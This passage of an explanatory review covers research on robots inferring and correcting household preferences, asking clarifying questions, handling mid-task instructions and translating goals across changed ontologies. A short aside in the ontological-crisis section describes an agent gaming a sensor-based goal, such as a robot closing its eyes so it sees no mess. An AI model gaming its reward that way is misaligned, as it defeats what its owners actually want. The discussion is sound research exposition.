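| Generalise | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mask | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add and generalise | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add and mask | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mask and generalise | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

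The masking method started with a long list of possible features and removed those it judged irrelevant. Both single-operation methods did well when the scenario required the kind of edit they make, and mostly did badly otherwise. The open-ended request gave unpredictable results, and its lowest score was on the scenario that only required adding a feature.

FLEX had an advantage here because the researchers built the scenarios from its three operations. They also used GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, for every method. A current model might handle the open-ended request much better, which would make the separate steps less important.

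When the researchers tested each operation separately, adding went wrong in 8.6% of 105 trials, generalising in 5.7% and masking in 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would involve at least one. FLEX's high scores suggest that many such errors do little harm, or that a later operation repairs them.

### Five corrections in a row

A household will correct its robot many times, and an edit that helps at first can cause problems later. The researchers therefore tested sequences of five corrections, changing the objects on the table between corrections. The coffee sequence shows how errors build up.

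At first there is only a bowl on the table. The person wrongly thinks it matters and tells the robot to go near it, so the robot adds a feature for the bowl. A laptop then appears, and the person says not to spill on it. Next, the bowl and the laptop overlap, so going near the bowl brings the robot towards the laptop, and the person tells it to ignore the bowl. In the fourth scene, a phone overlaps with the laptop. The robot avoids both, and the person is satisfied.

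In the last scene, the laptop is gone. If the robot still has a feature only for the laptop, it now carries the coffee over the phone. Its interpretation was already too narrow in the fourth scene, but nobody could have told from its behaviour there. An owner who judges a robot only by its behaviour will miss errors like this until a change in the surroundings exposes them.

Similar sequences involved a lit candle near paper and a bowling ball near glassware. FLEX learned the intended preference after one or two corrections and kept performing well in both earlier and later scenes. The other methods got worse as corrections accumulated, because they collected irrelevant features or failed to widen narrow ones.

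Twelve people then typed their own corrections. They watched simulations instead of a real arm because some of the other methods produced erratic movements. The researchers chose the preference to be taught in each task, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and showed participants the robot's current path and the path it should take. Participants rated FLEX higher than the adding-only method for performing the task, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended changes. Between FLEX and the masking method, only the difference in ratings for understanding intent was statistically significant.

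In a separate test, the researchers combined these typed corrections with experts' demonstrations on a real robot arm, and FLEX again learned the intended preferences by the end of each sequence. The study is good evidence that FLEX can handle the way people phrase corrections. But most people share all of the preferences tested, and a language model could easily have guessed them.

### How far one remark should reach

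A robot can generalise too little, as in the phone example, or too much. A remark about a laptop might apply to that laptop, all laptops, electronics or everything that water can damage. The robot can't tell from the remark alone which of these the owner meant.

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) deals with the same choice when the person makes no remark. The system gives a language model the person's demonstrations and ordinary paths through the same scenes, and prompts it to infer what purpose would explain the difference. From paths that keep coffee away from a laptop, the model should infer that the person wants to keep liquids away from things that water would damage. When the robot encounters a new object, the model checks whether a familiar one plays the same role for that purpose. If so, the robot treats the new object as the familiar one, without changing its reward function.

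This can find similarities between objects that look different. If someone packs a paintbrush for an art class, a system that compares images may pack a dish scrubber next, and one that compares words may pack a toothbrush, while GIFT packs modelling clay. In simulated tests with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, GIFT was about 20% more successful than the next best method at predicting which of two paths a person would prefer when packing a bag or filling a drawer. The improvement was 7% in tests with mugs and spills.

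Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the language model can describe a purpose too broadly or too narrowly, and that GIFT cannot abstain when a decision is uncertain. Its decisions are also all or nothing, so anything that counts as a laptop, whether a phone or a two-dollar calculator, gets the laptop's full weight.

How readily a robot should generalise depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a detour around the phone loses 1 point, and carrying coffee over it loses 5 points on average if the owner cares about it. The robot should take the detour if there is more than a 20% chance that she does. If she tells it to throw away an old magazine, throwing out the others as well might gain 1 point if she meant all of them and lose 20 if she didn't. The robot would then have to be more than 95% sure that she meant them all. It should therefore be much quicker to extend a prohibition than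 a permission. But if it extended every prohibition, it would become as overcautious as a worst-case planner.

Neither system makes this calculation. Both rely on the language model's common sense. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges that this works for widely held preferences but breaks down for personal or counterintuitive ones. Suppose the owner's grandfather carved the wooden bowl, and she has asked the robot to keep coffee away from it. When she later mentions only the laptop, FLEX reconsiders the bowl too. The language model can see her earlier remarks, so it may still treat the bowl as relevant. The coffee tests don't show whether it would, because the bowl was irrelevant in all of them.

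If FLEX removes the bowl from its list of features by mistake, further demonstrations can't restore it, unlike in Masked IRL, because in FLEX they only set the weights of features still on the list. But if the robot told the owner about each edit, she could catch the mistake before the robot picked up the mug, just as she could with TidyBot's written rules.

### A robot that notices its own gap

All of these corrections depend on the owner noticing a problem, but Merker and colleagues want the robot to find some gaps itself. Their robot already has a feature for the laptop, but its teacher may not have shown how much that feature matters.

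The robot can look at how much each feature varies from one demonstration to the next. Suppose a person demonstrates the coffee task five times. She never tilts the mug by more than two degrees, but she passes 10, 45, 25, 60 and 15 centimetres from the laptop. She was clearly trying to keep the mug upright. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been concentrating too hard on the mug to think about it.

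Merker and colleagues express this by giving each feature its own β, which represents how much attention the person paid to it:

P(path) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁ + β₂w₂φ₂ + …)

The weight w is how much she really cares. The demonstrations depend only on the product βw, which is zero if she is either indifferent (w = 0) or inattentive (β = 0), so the robot can't tell which is true, however many demonstrations she gives in the same way. Most methods assume she is indifferent, so their robots would learn to ignore the laptop.

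The robot decides how much variation in a feature is suspicious by comparing it with the variation in simulated demonstrations by people who do and don't attend to that feature. A language model first rules out features that a typical person wouldn't care about, such as distance from a fork. The robot then says which of the remaining features it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that focus on them. When it learns from the new demonstrations, it assumes high attention to the features it named and low attention to the rest, and it assumes the reverse for the original demonstrations.

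Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm and a mug. The robot asked for new demonstrations either with no guidance, after showing the path it would take, or after naming the feature it was unsure about. On a scale from 0 to 1, the learned reward improved by 0.021 on average when the robot named the feature. It got worse by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 when the robot showed its path.

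The differences are small, and the robot always named the right feature because the researchers had chosen it. The study therefore tests whether asking about the right feature helps, not whether the robot can work out which feature to ask about. The gain also depended on the assumptions about attention. When the researchers treated all demonstrations alike, those that followed an explanation made the reward worse by 0.017. When they applied the attention assumptions to all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. The explanation seems to have helped mainly by changing how the robot interpreted what people did next.

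People also interpreted the robot's wording differently. When it said it was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some demonstrated a safe working distance and others moved as far away as they could. The researchers had also told everyone to care about all four features, so the study couldn't show whether the robot would recognise when someone didn't care about one. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether a feature matters. Participants didn't find the task any less demanding with explanations, and as many preferred seeing the robot's path as hearing what it was unsure about.

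### Letting the person choose

Asking for more demonstrations also requires more work from someone who has already had difficulty demonstrating the task. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the same researchers have the robot show two paths and ask which is better. The robot keeps what it learned about the features its teacher attended to, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then picks the pair of paths it expects to learn the most from asking about. These usually differ in the neglected features, because it is most uncertain about those.

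In simulation, the learned reward after five questions was on average 13% better than with a standard method that kept the misleading lessons from the demonstrations. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions. Twelve people then answered ten questions per task. The revised starting beliefs and an explanation of what to look for each improved the result, and they worked best together. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer. However, the researchers again told the robot which features its teacher had neglected.

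Participants rated the physical demand of comparing paths at 3.8 on average, compared with 31.7 for people in the earlier study who gave demonstrations after an explanation. Overall workload did not differ by a statistically significant amount, so comparing paths seems to reduce physical effort more than mental effort.

If the owner thinks only about the laptop, the robot can learn from her answers that she wants the mug further from it, but not how long a detour she would accept or how much she would let the mug tilt. In simulations where the teacher had neglected one feature, explanations helped at first, but the learned reward then got worse as the robot asked more questions. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. The researchers suggest that the robot should ask people to consider more features as it becomes surer about the neglected one,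 but they have not yet worked out when.

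## Searching, asking and taking new instructions during a task

Suppose someone tells a robot to get rid of whatever is making the kitchen smell. Even if the robot has a feature for everything its owner cares about, it may not know what would count as success, because nobody has found the source of the smell yet. It could be the bin, the drain or food behind the fridge. The robot has to work out part of the goal while pursuing it, by searching, asking, or listening when its owner says something new.

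*Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (Ravichandran, Diller et al., 2026) describes CLUE, a system for such tasks, and reports running it on Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. In the main example, the robot has to find "the barrel with the hazardous content" without being told where the barrels are or what would make one hazardous.

### A goal the robot has to discover

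CLUE treats the goal as an unknown set of acceptable end states. The robot gets evidence about which states belong to the set from the instruction and from what it sees during the task. It finishes by reporting an answer, and scores +1 if it is in an acceptable state when it answers, −1 if it isn't, and 0 if it runs out of actions without answering. Each action before the answer also shrinks the score slightly, to discourage unnecessary searching.

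These rules determine how sure the robot should be before it answers. Suppose it is 80% sure it has found the right barrel. Answering now would score 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. If the robot could find out for certain which barrel to report by taking two more actions, and each action multiplies the score by 0.95, checking first would score 0.95², or about 0.90. The robot should therefore check unless it is more than 95% sure.

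A real building has too many possible states for a robot to do this calculation exactly, so CLUE approximates it. A large language model writes a hypothesis that lists the goal, what the robot has confirmed, what it only supposes, what it has ruled out and what is still uncertain. At each step, the model reads the latest observation and the previous hypothesis, writes a new one and chooses an action. The robot can search its map, walk somewhere, inspect an object, pick something up, put it down or give its answer.

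The robot builds the map as it walks. Each small block of space in the map stores a numerical description of what the camera saw there, and a search for "barrel" returns the clusters of blocks whose descriptions best match the word. The descriptions are rough, so these clusters are only candidates. If a search for "red backpack" finds nothing, the model can try "backpack" and then "bag".

In the barrel example, the map shows three possible barrels. The robot inspects one and finds that it isn't a barrel. Tarps cover the other two, and although the instruction didn't mention tarps, the robot pulls them off so it can read the signs underneath. One sign indicates water and the other dangerous chemicals. Removing the tarps changes only the robot's plan, but reading the signs settles its interpretation because they give it a way to tell what "hazardous" means in this place.

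### Fifteen tasks in three places

Ravichandran and colleagues tested CLUE on 15 tasks in two indoor areas and outside an office park. Some tasks were requests for a particular object, such as a bag of a certain brand. Others were requests for something that would serve a purpose, such as transporting equipment for field experiments, ideally with somewhere to rest a laptop. In three tasks, the object was hidden.

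CLUE completed 13 of the 15 tasks. An "oracle", which used the same robot but received step-by-step instructions, completed 14. The researchers ran each task only once, so chance could easily have reversed this one-task difference. A planner with the same map and actions but no feedback completed three, and its gap from CLUE is too large to be due to chance. It walked to the first match on the map and stopped there, even if the match was wrong.

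CLUE took an average of 223 seconds per task, compared with 175 for the oracle, so working out what the task required added about 48 seconds. The extra time seems worthwhile, because CLUE had ten more successes than the planner without feedback.

The researchers also tested a system that catalogued the building in advance instead of searching during the task. It wrote descriptions of everything the robot had passed, then looked for the answer in them. It completed two of the nine laboratory tasks, while CLUE completed seven. The descriptions were accurate but too general, because the system wrote them before it knew the task, and it couldn't lift a tarp to see what was underneath.

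In a different kind of failure, CLUE suggested a packing box instead of a cart when someone said "I need something to carry my robot outside". More searching wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the mistake was about what the person wanted. Asking the person a question might have helped, but CLUE has no action for doing so.

### Deciding when to ask

A robot that asks about everything is tiresome, so a robot needs a rule for when it is unsure enough to ask. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) proposed one called KnowNo, which later work still uses as a reference point. In the paper's opening example, someone asks a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter.

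A language model first writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then scores the options as if it were answering a multiple-choice question. These scores look like probabilities but can be badly wrong, since a model can be confident about a mistake. KnowNo corrects for this with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that sets a cut-off using past cases:

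1. Collect a set of example scenarios and label the right option in each. Ren and colleagues used 400.
2. Record the score that the model gave to the right option in each scenario.
3. Sort these scores from highest to lowest and choose a cut-off that the desired share of them reach. For a success rate of 85%, the cut-off is the 341st highest of the 400 scores.
4. In a new scenario, keep every option that scores at least as high as the cut-off. If only one remains, do it. If more than one remains, ask the person to choose.

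The cut-off is the 341st score rather than the 340th, which would be exactly 85%, because the calculation counts the new scenario as well as the 400 old ones. Ren and colleagues also lower the cut-off slightly in case the examples they collected were unusually easy, so the robot keeps more options.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.2 and the owner says "Wipe down the table". The model gives the kitchen table 0.45, the living room table 0.35, the garden table 0.15, the desk 0.05 and the fifth option 0. Two tables are above the cut-off, so the robot asks which one she means. If the kitchen table had scored 0.75 and every other option had scored below 0.2, the robot would have wiped it without asking. A designer who wanted fewer mistakes would have to lower the cut-off. At 0.1, the garden table would also be above it, and the robot would ask more often and offer more choices.

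The method's guarantee doesn't require a good language model. If the model is poor, right options often get low scores, so the cut-off falls and the robot asks for help more often. In an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, KnowNo chose the right plan in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. Without help, the same model was right in 62%. With a weaker model, tested without a physical robot, KnowNo was still right in 87% of trials but asked for help in 86%. Today's models would probably need less help.

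Robots ask more questions during longer tasks. A robot arm that sorted toy food by a person's partly known preferences had to ask at least one question in 92% of trials to reach a target success rate of 75%.

### Circumstances that the examples did not cover

The guarantee holds only if new scenarios come from the same mixture as the 400 examples. Suppose nine in ten examples involved ordinary mess and one in ten involved a hygiene risk, such as juices from raw chicken. Suppose also that the right option reached the cut-off in 92% of the ordinary cases but only 22% of the risky ones. The overall rate would still be 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 22%, or 85%, which is the guaranteed rate.

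The robot then goes to a home where half of the cleaning involves a hygiene risk. Its success rate there is 0.5 × 92% + 0.5 × 22%, or 57%. The robot gets no warning of the change. If a dry wipe is the only option above the cut-off, it wipes the chicken board without asking. The 85% in the original setting was also an average, combining crumbs, which the robot nearly always handled correctly, with chicken, which it usually got wrong.

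As with Alice's lava, the robot can be confidently wrong about anything the examples left out. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect its examples in the user's own home, with the user explaining what she meant each time. Labelling 400 simple scenarios took them about an hour and a half, and 400 longer ones took about four hours. A household might do that once, but probably not every time a baby arrived or someone developed an allergy.

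The guarantee also assumes that the robot has an accurate description of the scene, that it can carry out the chosen plan and that the person answers correctly. In the office kitchen, the physical robot completed the task in only 76% of trials, because it sometimes chose the right plan but failed to carry it out. Whether people answer correctly depends partly on the question.

### Choosing a question that people can answer

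*Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) describes a program for finding questions that are both informative and easy to answer. The program considers six visible attributes of the candidate objects (colour, size, shape, material, illustrations and any text) and measures how much uncertainty a question about each would remove, known as *information gain*.

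Suppose an owner asks for the spray, and there are four bottles under the sink, each equally likely to be the one they want. It takes two yes-or-no answers to pick out one of four, so the uncertainty is 2 bits. The bottles are all the same size, so asking about size gains nothing. Two are blue, one is green and one is white. If the robot asks about colour, half the time the answer will be blue, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, and half the time it will be green or white, which identifies the bottle. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.5 bits, so the gain is 1.5 bits. Each label has different text, so asking about the label gains all 2 bits, and the robot asks about the label.

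If all four colours were different, colour and text would tie, and the program would pick the attribute that people find easier to remember. To measure this, the researchers had 1,200 people look at a picture of an object, close it and rank the object's attributes by how memorable and useful they were. Text came first for books and drinks, colour for cups and shape for stuffed toys. Size came last for every kind of object.

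In a test with 120 scenes, people answered three versions of a question about each scene, and a vision-language model tried to identify the object from their answers. It succeeded 88.5% of the time with the program's questions, 79.4% with questions the model wrote freely, and 73.7% with questions about a single attribute the model chose. People also found the program's questions the easiest to answer. For a shelf of books, the program asked whether the person wanted the red, orange or white one. When writing freely, the model mentioned that there were several books, including one about OpenCV (a programming library), and asked which to bring.

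People found the model's single-attribute questions easier than its unrestricted ones but made more mistakes with them. The study doesn't show how much ranking the attributes helped, because it didn't test a version of the model that used information gain alone. It also covered only scenes that one good question could resolve. Participants could see the objects while they answered, unlike someone calling from another room.

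Information gain also doesn't measure how much harm a mistake would do, which is a drawback for housework. Choosing between two identical glasses involves 1 bit of uncertainty, and so does choosing between bleach and furniture polish. A robot that can ask only one question should ask about the bleach, because a mistake there would do more harm.

### Facts that only the owner knows

In *ONTOPLAN*, Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026) ran a small but clear test of what a robot loses when it can't ask questions. Their planning system works in simulated houses and has a complete list of rooms and objects, so it never has to search. They gave it ten ambiguous instructions, such as to bring the book that the user was reading yesterday to "my room". In one version of the test, a person answered the system's questions, and in the other it always received the same reply: "Do not ask follow-up questions.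 Make reasonable assumptions and continue planning."

With a person's answers, the system reached the intended goal in eight of the ten tasks. With the fixed reply, it reached the goal in one, although a robot could have carried out eight of its plans from start to finish. At least seven of those eight plans would have given the user the wrong result.

Two of the instructions were about tidying. After a meal, the user asked the robot to clean up the desk in the dining room. The system found a sugar bowl, a salt shaker and a pepper shaker and asked what to do with each. The user wanted them in a cupboard in the same room. On the living room desk, it found two books and two mugs, which the user wanted in a wall cabinet. Many people would have put the books on a shelf and taken the mugs to the kitchen, so common sense was a poor predictor of what this user wanted. A written household memory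 might have helped, but it probably wouldn't record which book someone was reading yesterday.

A question can be useful even if it offers the wrong choices, as long as the person can give a different answer. When the user asked for the thing that broke during yesterday's cooking, the system asked whether that was a kitchen drawer or a vegetable basket, and the user replied that it was the oven. But answers didn't always help. The user explained which cupboard some plates belonged in, and the system still failed to put them there.

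The same fixed reply did little visible harm when instructions contained all the necessary information. The system completed 89% of 150 such instructions. A designer who tested a robot only on clear instructions could therefore conclude that it never needs to ask.

Questions also help with impossible requests. The system asked for clarification on nine out of ten of these. For example, when told to put the refrigerator inside the microwave, it asked what the user hoped to achieve. It took the remaining request, to turn on a book, to mean turning on a lamp.

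### Looking, looking up or asking

A robot may need to look up some facts and ask its owner about others. Suppose it is clearing up after a party and picks up a pizza box. It can see that the cardboard is greasy, but it has to look up the local rules to find out whether greasy cardboard goes in the recycling, since the owner may well have them wrong. Only the owner can tell it that her son wants the box for a school project.

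| Source | Main cost | What it can settle | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking | The robot's time | What is there, what state it is in, what a label says | What the owner has in mind |
| Looking up | Keeping the source current and choosing the right one | Local rules, product instructions, recorded preferences | What is in this room today, preferences that nobody recorded |
| Asking | The owner's attention | Her wishes, plans and memories | Facts she doesn't know or remembers wrongly |

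When two sources might settle the same point, the robot can compare the penalties it assigns to using them. Suppose the penalty is 1 for looking in the next room and 5 for interrupting the owner, and looking has a 60% chance of settling the matter. If the robot looks first and asks only if that fails, the average penalty is 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 3, compared with 5 for asking straight away. If the chance is only 10%, looking first gives an average of 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so the robot should ask straight away. In general, it should look first if the chance of success is greater than the penalty for looking divided by the penalty for asking, which here is 20%.

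This assumes that the robot can tell whether looking has answered its question. CLUE accepted its packing box, so under this rule it would never have asked.

### Adding a job to one already under way

Owners also give instructions without being asked, often while the robot is busy with another task. *CIRRA* (Zhang, Nan and colleagues, 2026) studies what a robot should do with such an instruction. The system can add the new job to its current task, leave it for later, interrupt its current task or ask for clarification.

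How the robot should respond to a new instruction depends on what it is doing. If it is cleaning the bathroom and the owner says, "Wipe the mirror too while you're in there", it should wipe the mirror before it leaves. If it is in the kitchen and she mentions that the bathroom mirror needs wiping, that can wait. If the children have spilled juice all over the living room and she wants it cleaned up now, the robot should interrupt its work. If she says, "Clean up the mess when you can", it should ask which mess.

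CIRRA first uses a language model to check whether each action in the instruction matches exactly one of the robot's skills, and whether it is clear where the action should happen. If either is unclear, CIRRA asks a question and offers a few answers that fit the robot's skills and the rooms in the house.

It then breaks the clarified instruction into steps and fits them into the existing plan. Suppose the plan is to walk to the bathroom, scrub the bath, rinse it, walk to the bedroom and make the bed. Wiping the mirror would naturally go in the first visit to the bathroom, either before scrubbing, between scrubbing and rinsing, or after rinsing. The language model checks whether wiping the mirror conflicts with anything else in that visit, then scores the three positions. If there is a conflict, CIRRA looks for a later visit to the same room. If the plan already includes wiping the mirror,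 it adds nothing. The original steps always stay in the same order.

The system also has to determine when it can safely stop. Zhang and colleagues label each skill as one that the robot can interrupt at any time, only at certain points, or not at all. For example, a robot can stop walking at any time, but if it is stacking cubes, it should first put down the one it is holding. If it is hanging a roll of tape on a rack, it has to finish.

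To test the decisions, the researchers wrote 120 text episodes set in an eight-room house. CIRRA made the right decision in 74.2% of them, compared with 44.2% for the best of the methods that have a language model rewrite the plan. Some of those methods dropped or reordered steps that the owner was still expecting. One did so in 84 of the 120 episodes. Most of CIRRA's mistakes came from misreading the instruction, and more than half ended in an unnecessary question instead of a wrong action.

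Simply asking the same language model which of the four responses to choose came closer to CIRRA's accuracy, with the right choice 59.2% of the time. With a larger model, this simpler method was right 87.5% of the time and CIRRA was right 91.6% of the time. Much of CIRRA's advantage in choosing a response therefore disappears as models improve, but choosing a response doesn't determine where the new step should go.

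The researchers also wrote the correct answers by the same principles the system follows. One rule is that a vague destination such as "out" or "the usual place" always calls for a question. CIRRA should therefore ask where to take the kitchen recycling, but an owner who has had to answer that every week may disagree.

On a humanoid robot working at two tables, CIRRA made the right decision in 95.6% of 125 trials. It interrupted its work at the right moment every time, while the other methods did so in at most 51.6% of trials. The trials excluded attempts where the robot failed to grasp an object, and they didn't test the clarifying questions.

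CIRRA doesn't drop old steps, which protects the owner's earlier instructions from a language model's mistakes. But the owner may want to change those instructions. If she tells a robot to throw away the bottles on the table and then remembers that one of them is a vase, she wants the robot to put the vase back rather than add a new step to its plan.

### Remarks that change the job

*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can respond to a user's remarks during a task. In one demonstration, a robot clearing a table picks up a bowl to put away. The user says "that's not trash", and the robot puts the bowl back down.

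The system has two levels. The upper level is a vision-language model that takes the user's words and the camera images and produces a short command, such as "pick up the cup". The lower level turns that command into movements. The upper level runs again every second and as soon as the user speaks. Its camera images show what the robot is holding, so it can identify what the user means by "that".

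Ordinary recordings of robots at work contain few remarks like this, so the researchers generated some. They recorded people operating the robots by remote control and cut the recordings into actions lasting one to three seconds. They showed each action to another vision-language model and had it invent something a user might have said just before. A system trained without these remarks ignored "this is not trash" and carried on.

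Shi and colleagues tested the system on clearing tables, making sandwiches and fetching groceries, with 20 trials per task for each method. The table requests included clearing only the trash, only the dishes or only "yellowish things". The robot had to distinguish paper cups, which are trash, from reusable plastic ones, which are dishes, and leave alone objects it would normally clear. An evaluator who didn't know which method was running judged whether each command matched what the user wanted. On average, the system's accuracy was more than 40% higher than when GPT-4o wrote the commands. GPT-4o often lost track of the scene, and one of its commands was "pick up bermuda triangle". It had not been trained on the robots' data, and a current model would probably do better.

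When a human expert wrote the commands instead, the lower level carried them out almost perfectly. The main difficulty in these tasks was understanding, whereas in the complete household jobs of *RobotAgentBench* it was movement. Each trial covered one task, so the trials don't show whether the robot would spare the same bowl the next day, or other bowls like it.

In *Do this instead*, Thierauf, Thielstrom and colleagues (2022) consider what a robot should do when a correction arrives at different stages of a job. They study people who correct their own instructions, as in "Actually, go to the Alpha desk". Their system recognises a correction by words such as "actually", "sorry" and "I mean", and by its similarity to the previous instruction. The similarity test is needed because a sentence such as "Wait for me to give you the block" contains a typical correcting word, "wait", without correcting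 anything.

If a person corrects the robot while teaching it a new routine, the robot should leave the mistaken step out of what it learns. Otherwise, a robot that was redirected from the wrong desk to the right one would repeat the detour every time it ran the routine. If the robot gets a new instruction partway through a job, it can stop and switch, but it may first have to undo any changes it has already made.

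To decide what to undo, the robot compares the current state with the new goal. In one demonstration, a robot arm was assembling a meal of soda, fries and chicken, and had put the soda on the plate when the operator asked for peaches, cereal and milk instead. The soda conflicted with the new goal, so the arm removed it before starting again. In another demonstration, only the peanut butter was on the plate when the operator asked for fries instead of grapes. The new meal also included peanut butter, so the arm left it there.

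The researchers compared the system's interpretations with those of 30 people in an online survey. People agreed with it in 997 of 1,080 answers, or 92%. Agreement was lowest, at 79%, for instructions like "Move down" followed by "Move up instead". The system interpreted these as cancelling the downward move before moving up, but "up" could also mean up from its current position. Telling a mopping robot "a bit drier" is similarly ambiguous about the starting point.

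The system cannot handle a correction that arrives after the robot has done something irreversible. Thierauf and colleagues point out that it cannot unbreak an object. If a robot can reverse a wrong guess in a few moves, it may do better to guess and wait for the owner to object than to interrupt her with a question. But it should ask before mopping a floor with a chalk drawing on it, because it can't restore the drawing.

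## A robot whose model of the world changes

A robot can ask about a vase or a chalk drawing only if it has some way to represent one. The robots described so far mostly lacked a single fact or feature that someone could supply. But a robot's basic description of the world can also turn out to be wrong. Suppose a kitchen robot recognises only two states of a worktop, dirty and clean, and its goal is to make every worktop clean. In its model, a worktop with no visible dirt has nothing on it. The robot then learns that microbes exist. In its new model, a worktop with no visible dirt can be either bare or covered in bacteria, and the old goal doesn't determine which counts as clean.

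A robot's *ontology* is the set of things and states it uses to describe the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) used the term *ontological crisis* for a situation in which an agent adopts a better ontology but its goal still refers to the old one. In his example, an agent has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and its goal defines temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches from classical to quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects. Its new model may not mention atoms at all, so the agent can't tell how well it is doing until it translates its goal into the new model's terms.

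A designer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which stay the same whatever the robot's ontology. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people want changes in the world, and a reading is only a proxy that the agent may manipulate. For example, a robot whose goal is to see no mess could close its eyes. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) takes a similar approach. Its agent can revise its beliefs about what causes what, but utility is always a variable in its model, and the paper suggests assuming that the agent can observe it. This assumption makes it easier to study how beliefs change, but a kitchen robot might get its first reading of utility only when the family falls ill two days later.

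### A corridor with an extra place

De Blanc's own method translates the goal, and he demonstrates it on a very small world. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. Its sensor shows whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers the corridor has five places.

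The method is to find a map, φ, from the new places to the old ones. The map runs in this direction because the goal, U, assigns scores only to old places. The agent scores a new place by translating it into the old ontology with φ and then applying U, so the translated goal is U∘φ. A new place may not match any single old place, so φ gives each old place a probability. A second map, φ⁻¹, runs from old to new, although it may not exactly reverse the first.

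De Blanc wants each model to be able to do the other's job. Let T₀ and T₁ be the old and new models' predictions of where an action leads, and let A₀ and A₁ be their predictions of what the sensor shows in each place. For every action, the maps should satisfy:

φ⁻¹ ∘ T₀ ∘ φ ≈ T₁ and φ ∘ T₁ ∘ φ⁻¹ ≈ T₀

A₀ ∘ φ ≈ A₁ and A₁ ∘ φ⁻¹ ≈ A₀

Each expression works from right to left. In the first, the agent translates a new place into old ones, uses the old model to predict the result of the action, and translates that result back. The answer should match the new model's own prediction. The second line requires matching places to give matching sensor readings. It needs no translation back, since both models use the same sensor. (De Blanc's text describes this version. His printed formula has an extra map in the sensor terms, which makes the matrix sizes incompatible.)

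The program measures each mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. If the correct outcome is certain, the mismatch is −ln of the probability that the translation gave it. A perfect prediction scores 0, and ruling out what actually happens gives an infinite penalty. The program starts with random maps and adjusts them step by step to reduce the total. This was the best φ from ten runs:

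| | New place 1 | New place 2 | New place 3 | New place 4 | New place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old place 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old place 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The original goal gives a score of 1 to old place 4 and 0 to the others, so the translated goal is the bottom row, (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The agent should walk to the new right end, as most people would expect.

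If the goal had been to stand at the third place, its translation would be the row above, (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0). The fourth place counts as full success and the middle place as about half a success, although the original goal did not allow for partial success. If each step subtracted 0.6 from the score, an agent in the middle would stay there and score 0.496 rather than move to the fourth place and score 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Nobody chose the value 0.496, which is a by-product of a doubtful translation.

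The program matches the new ends clearly to the old ones because the sensor readings at the ends differ from those everywhere else. If φ matched the new right end to an inner place, it would predict the wrong reading there and incur a large penalty. All the inner places give the same reading, so the program can match them only by how moves connect them. The new middle place is two steps from each end, and no place in the old corridor is. Old place 2 is one step from the left end and two from the right, and old place 3 is the reverse, so the program splits the new middle place almost evenly between them.

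The split also makes predictions worse. Moving right from the middle leads to the fourth place, but with de Blanc's two maps, the old model gives that outcome a probability of only 36% and gives 50% to the right end. De Blanc observes that translating into the other ontology and back nearly recovers the original information. That is true of the ends, but the middle place comes back as itself only 28% of the time.

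### The same method in a kitchen

The kitchen robot's new ontology has four states, since a worktop may or may not have visible dirt and may or may not have bacteria. Suppose the robot's only sensor is a camera. A worktop with bacteria but no visible dirt looks the same as one with neither, and a dry wipe changes the picture in the same way for both. The best map therefore matches both states to the old clean state, and the translated goal gives each a score of 1, so the robot leaves the bacteria on the board where someone cut up the chicken. It also gets no sign that anything is unclear, whereas in the corridor the half-mark for the middle place was such a sign.

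The map could change if the bacteria later had an effect the camera could see. For example, if they made the board slimy after a few days, the two clean-looking states would lead to different pictures, and the robot might class the contaminated board as partly dirty. But de Blanc's method preserves the distinctions that help the robot predict its sensor readings, and it does not represent anyone's health.

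De Blanc's method can't handle a new sensor, such as a swab test that would detect the bacteria, because it requires both models to have the same set of readings. He lists this limitation among the open problems, along with continuous models and large ontologies, and calls the method ad hoc. He also suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their understanding of the world changes.

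### When old signs stop agreeing

People have had to revise their concept of death as medicine changed. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, point out that it was once enough to define death as the heart stopping, because the other features of death reliably followed. Then surgeons learned to stop and restart a heart, and a patient whose heart had stopped could be walking the next day. A police AI that used the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. People now generally define death as brain death, and they would have to revise that too if doctors learned to rebuild brains.

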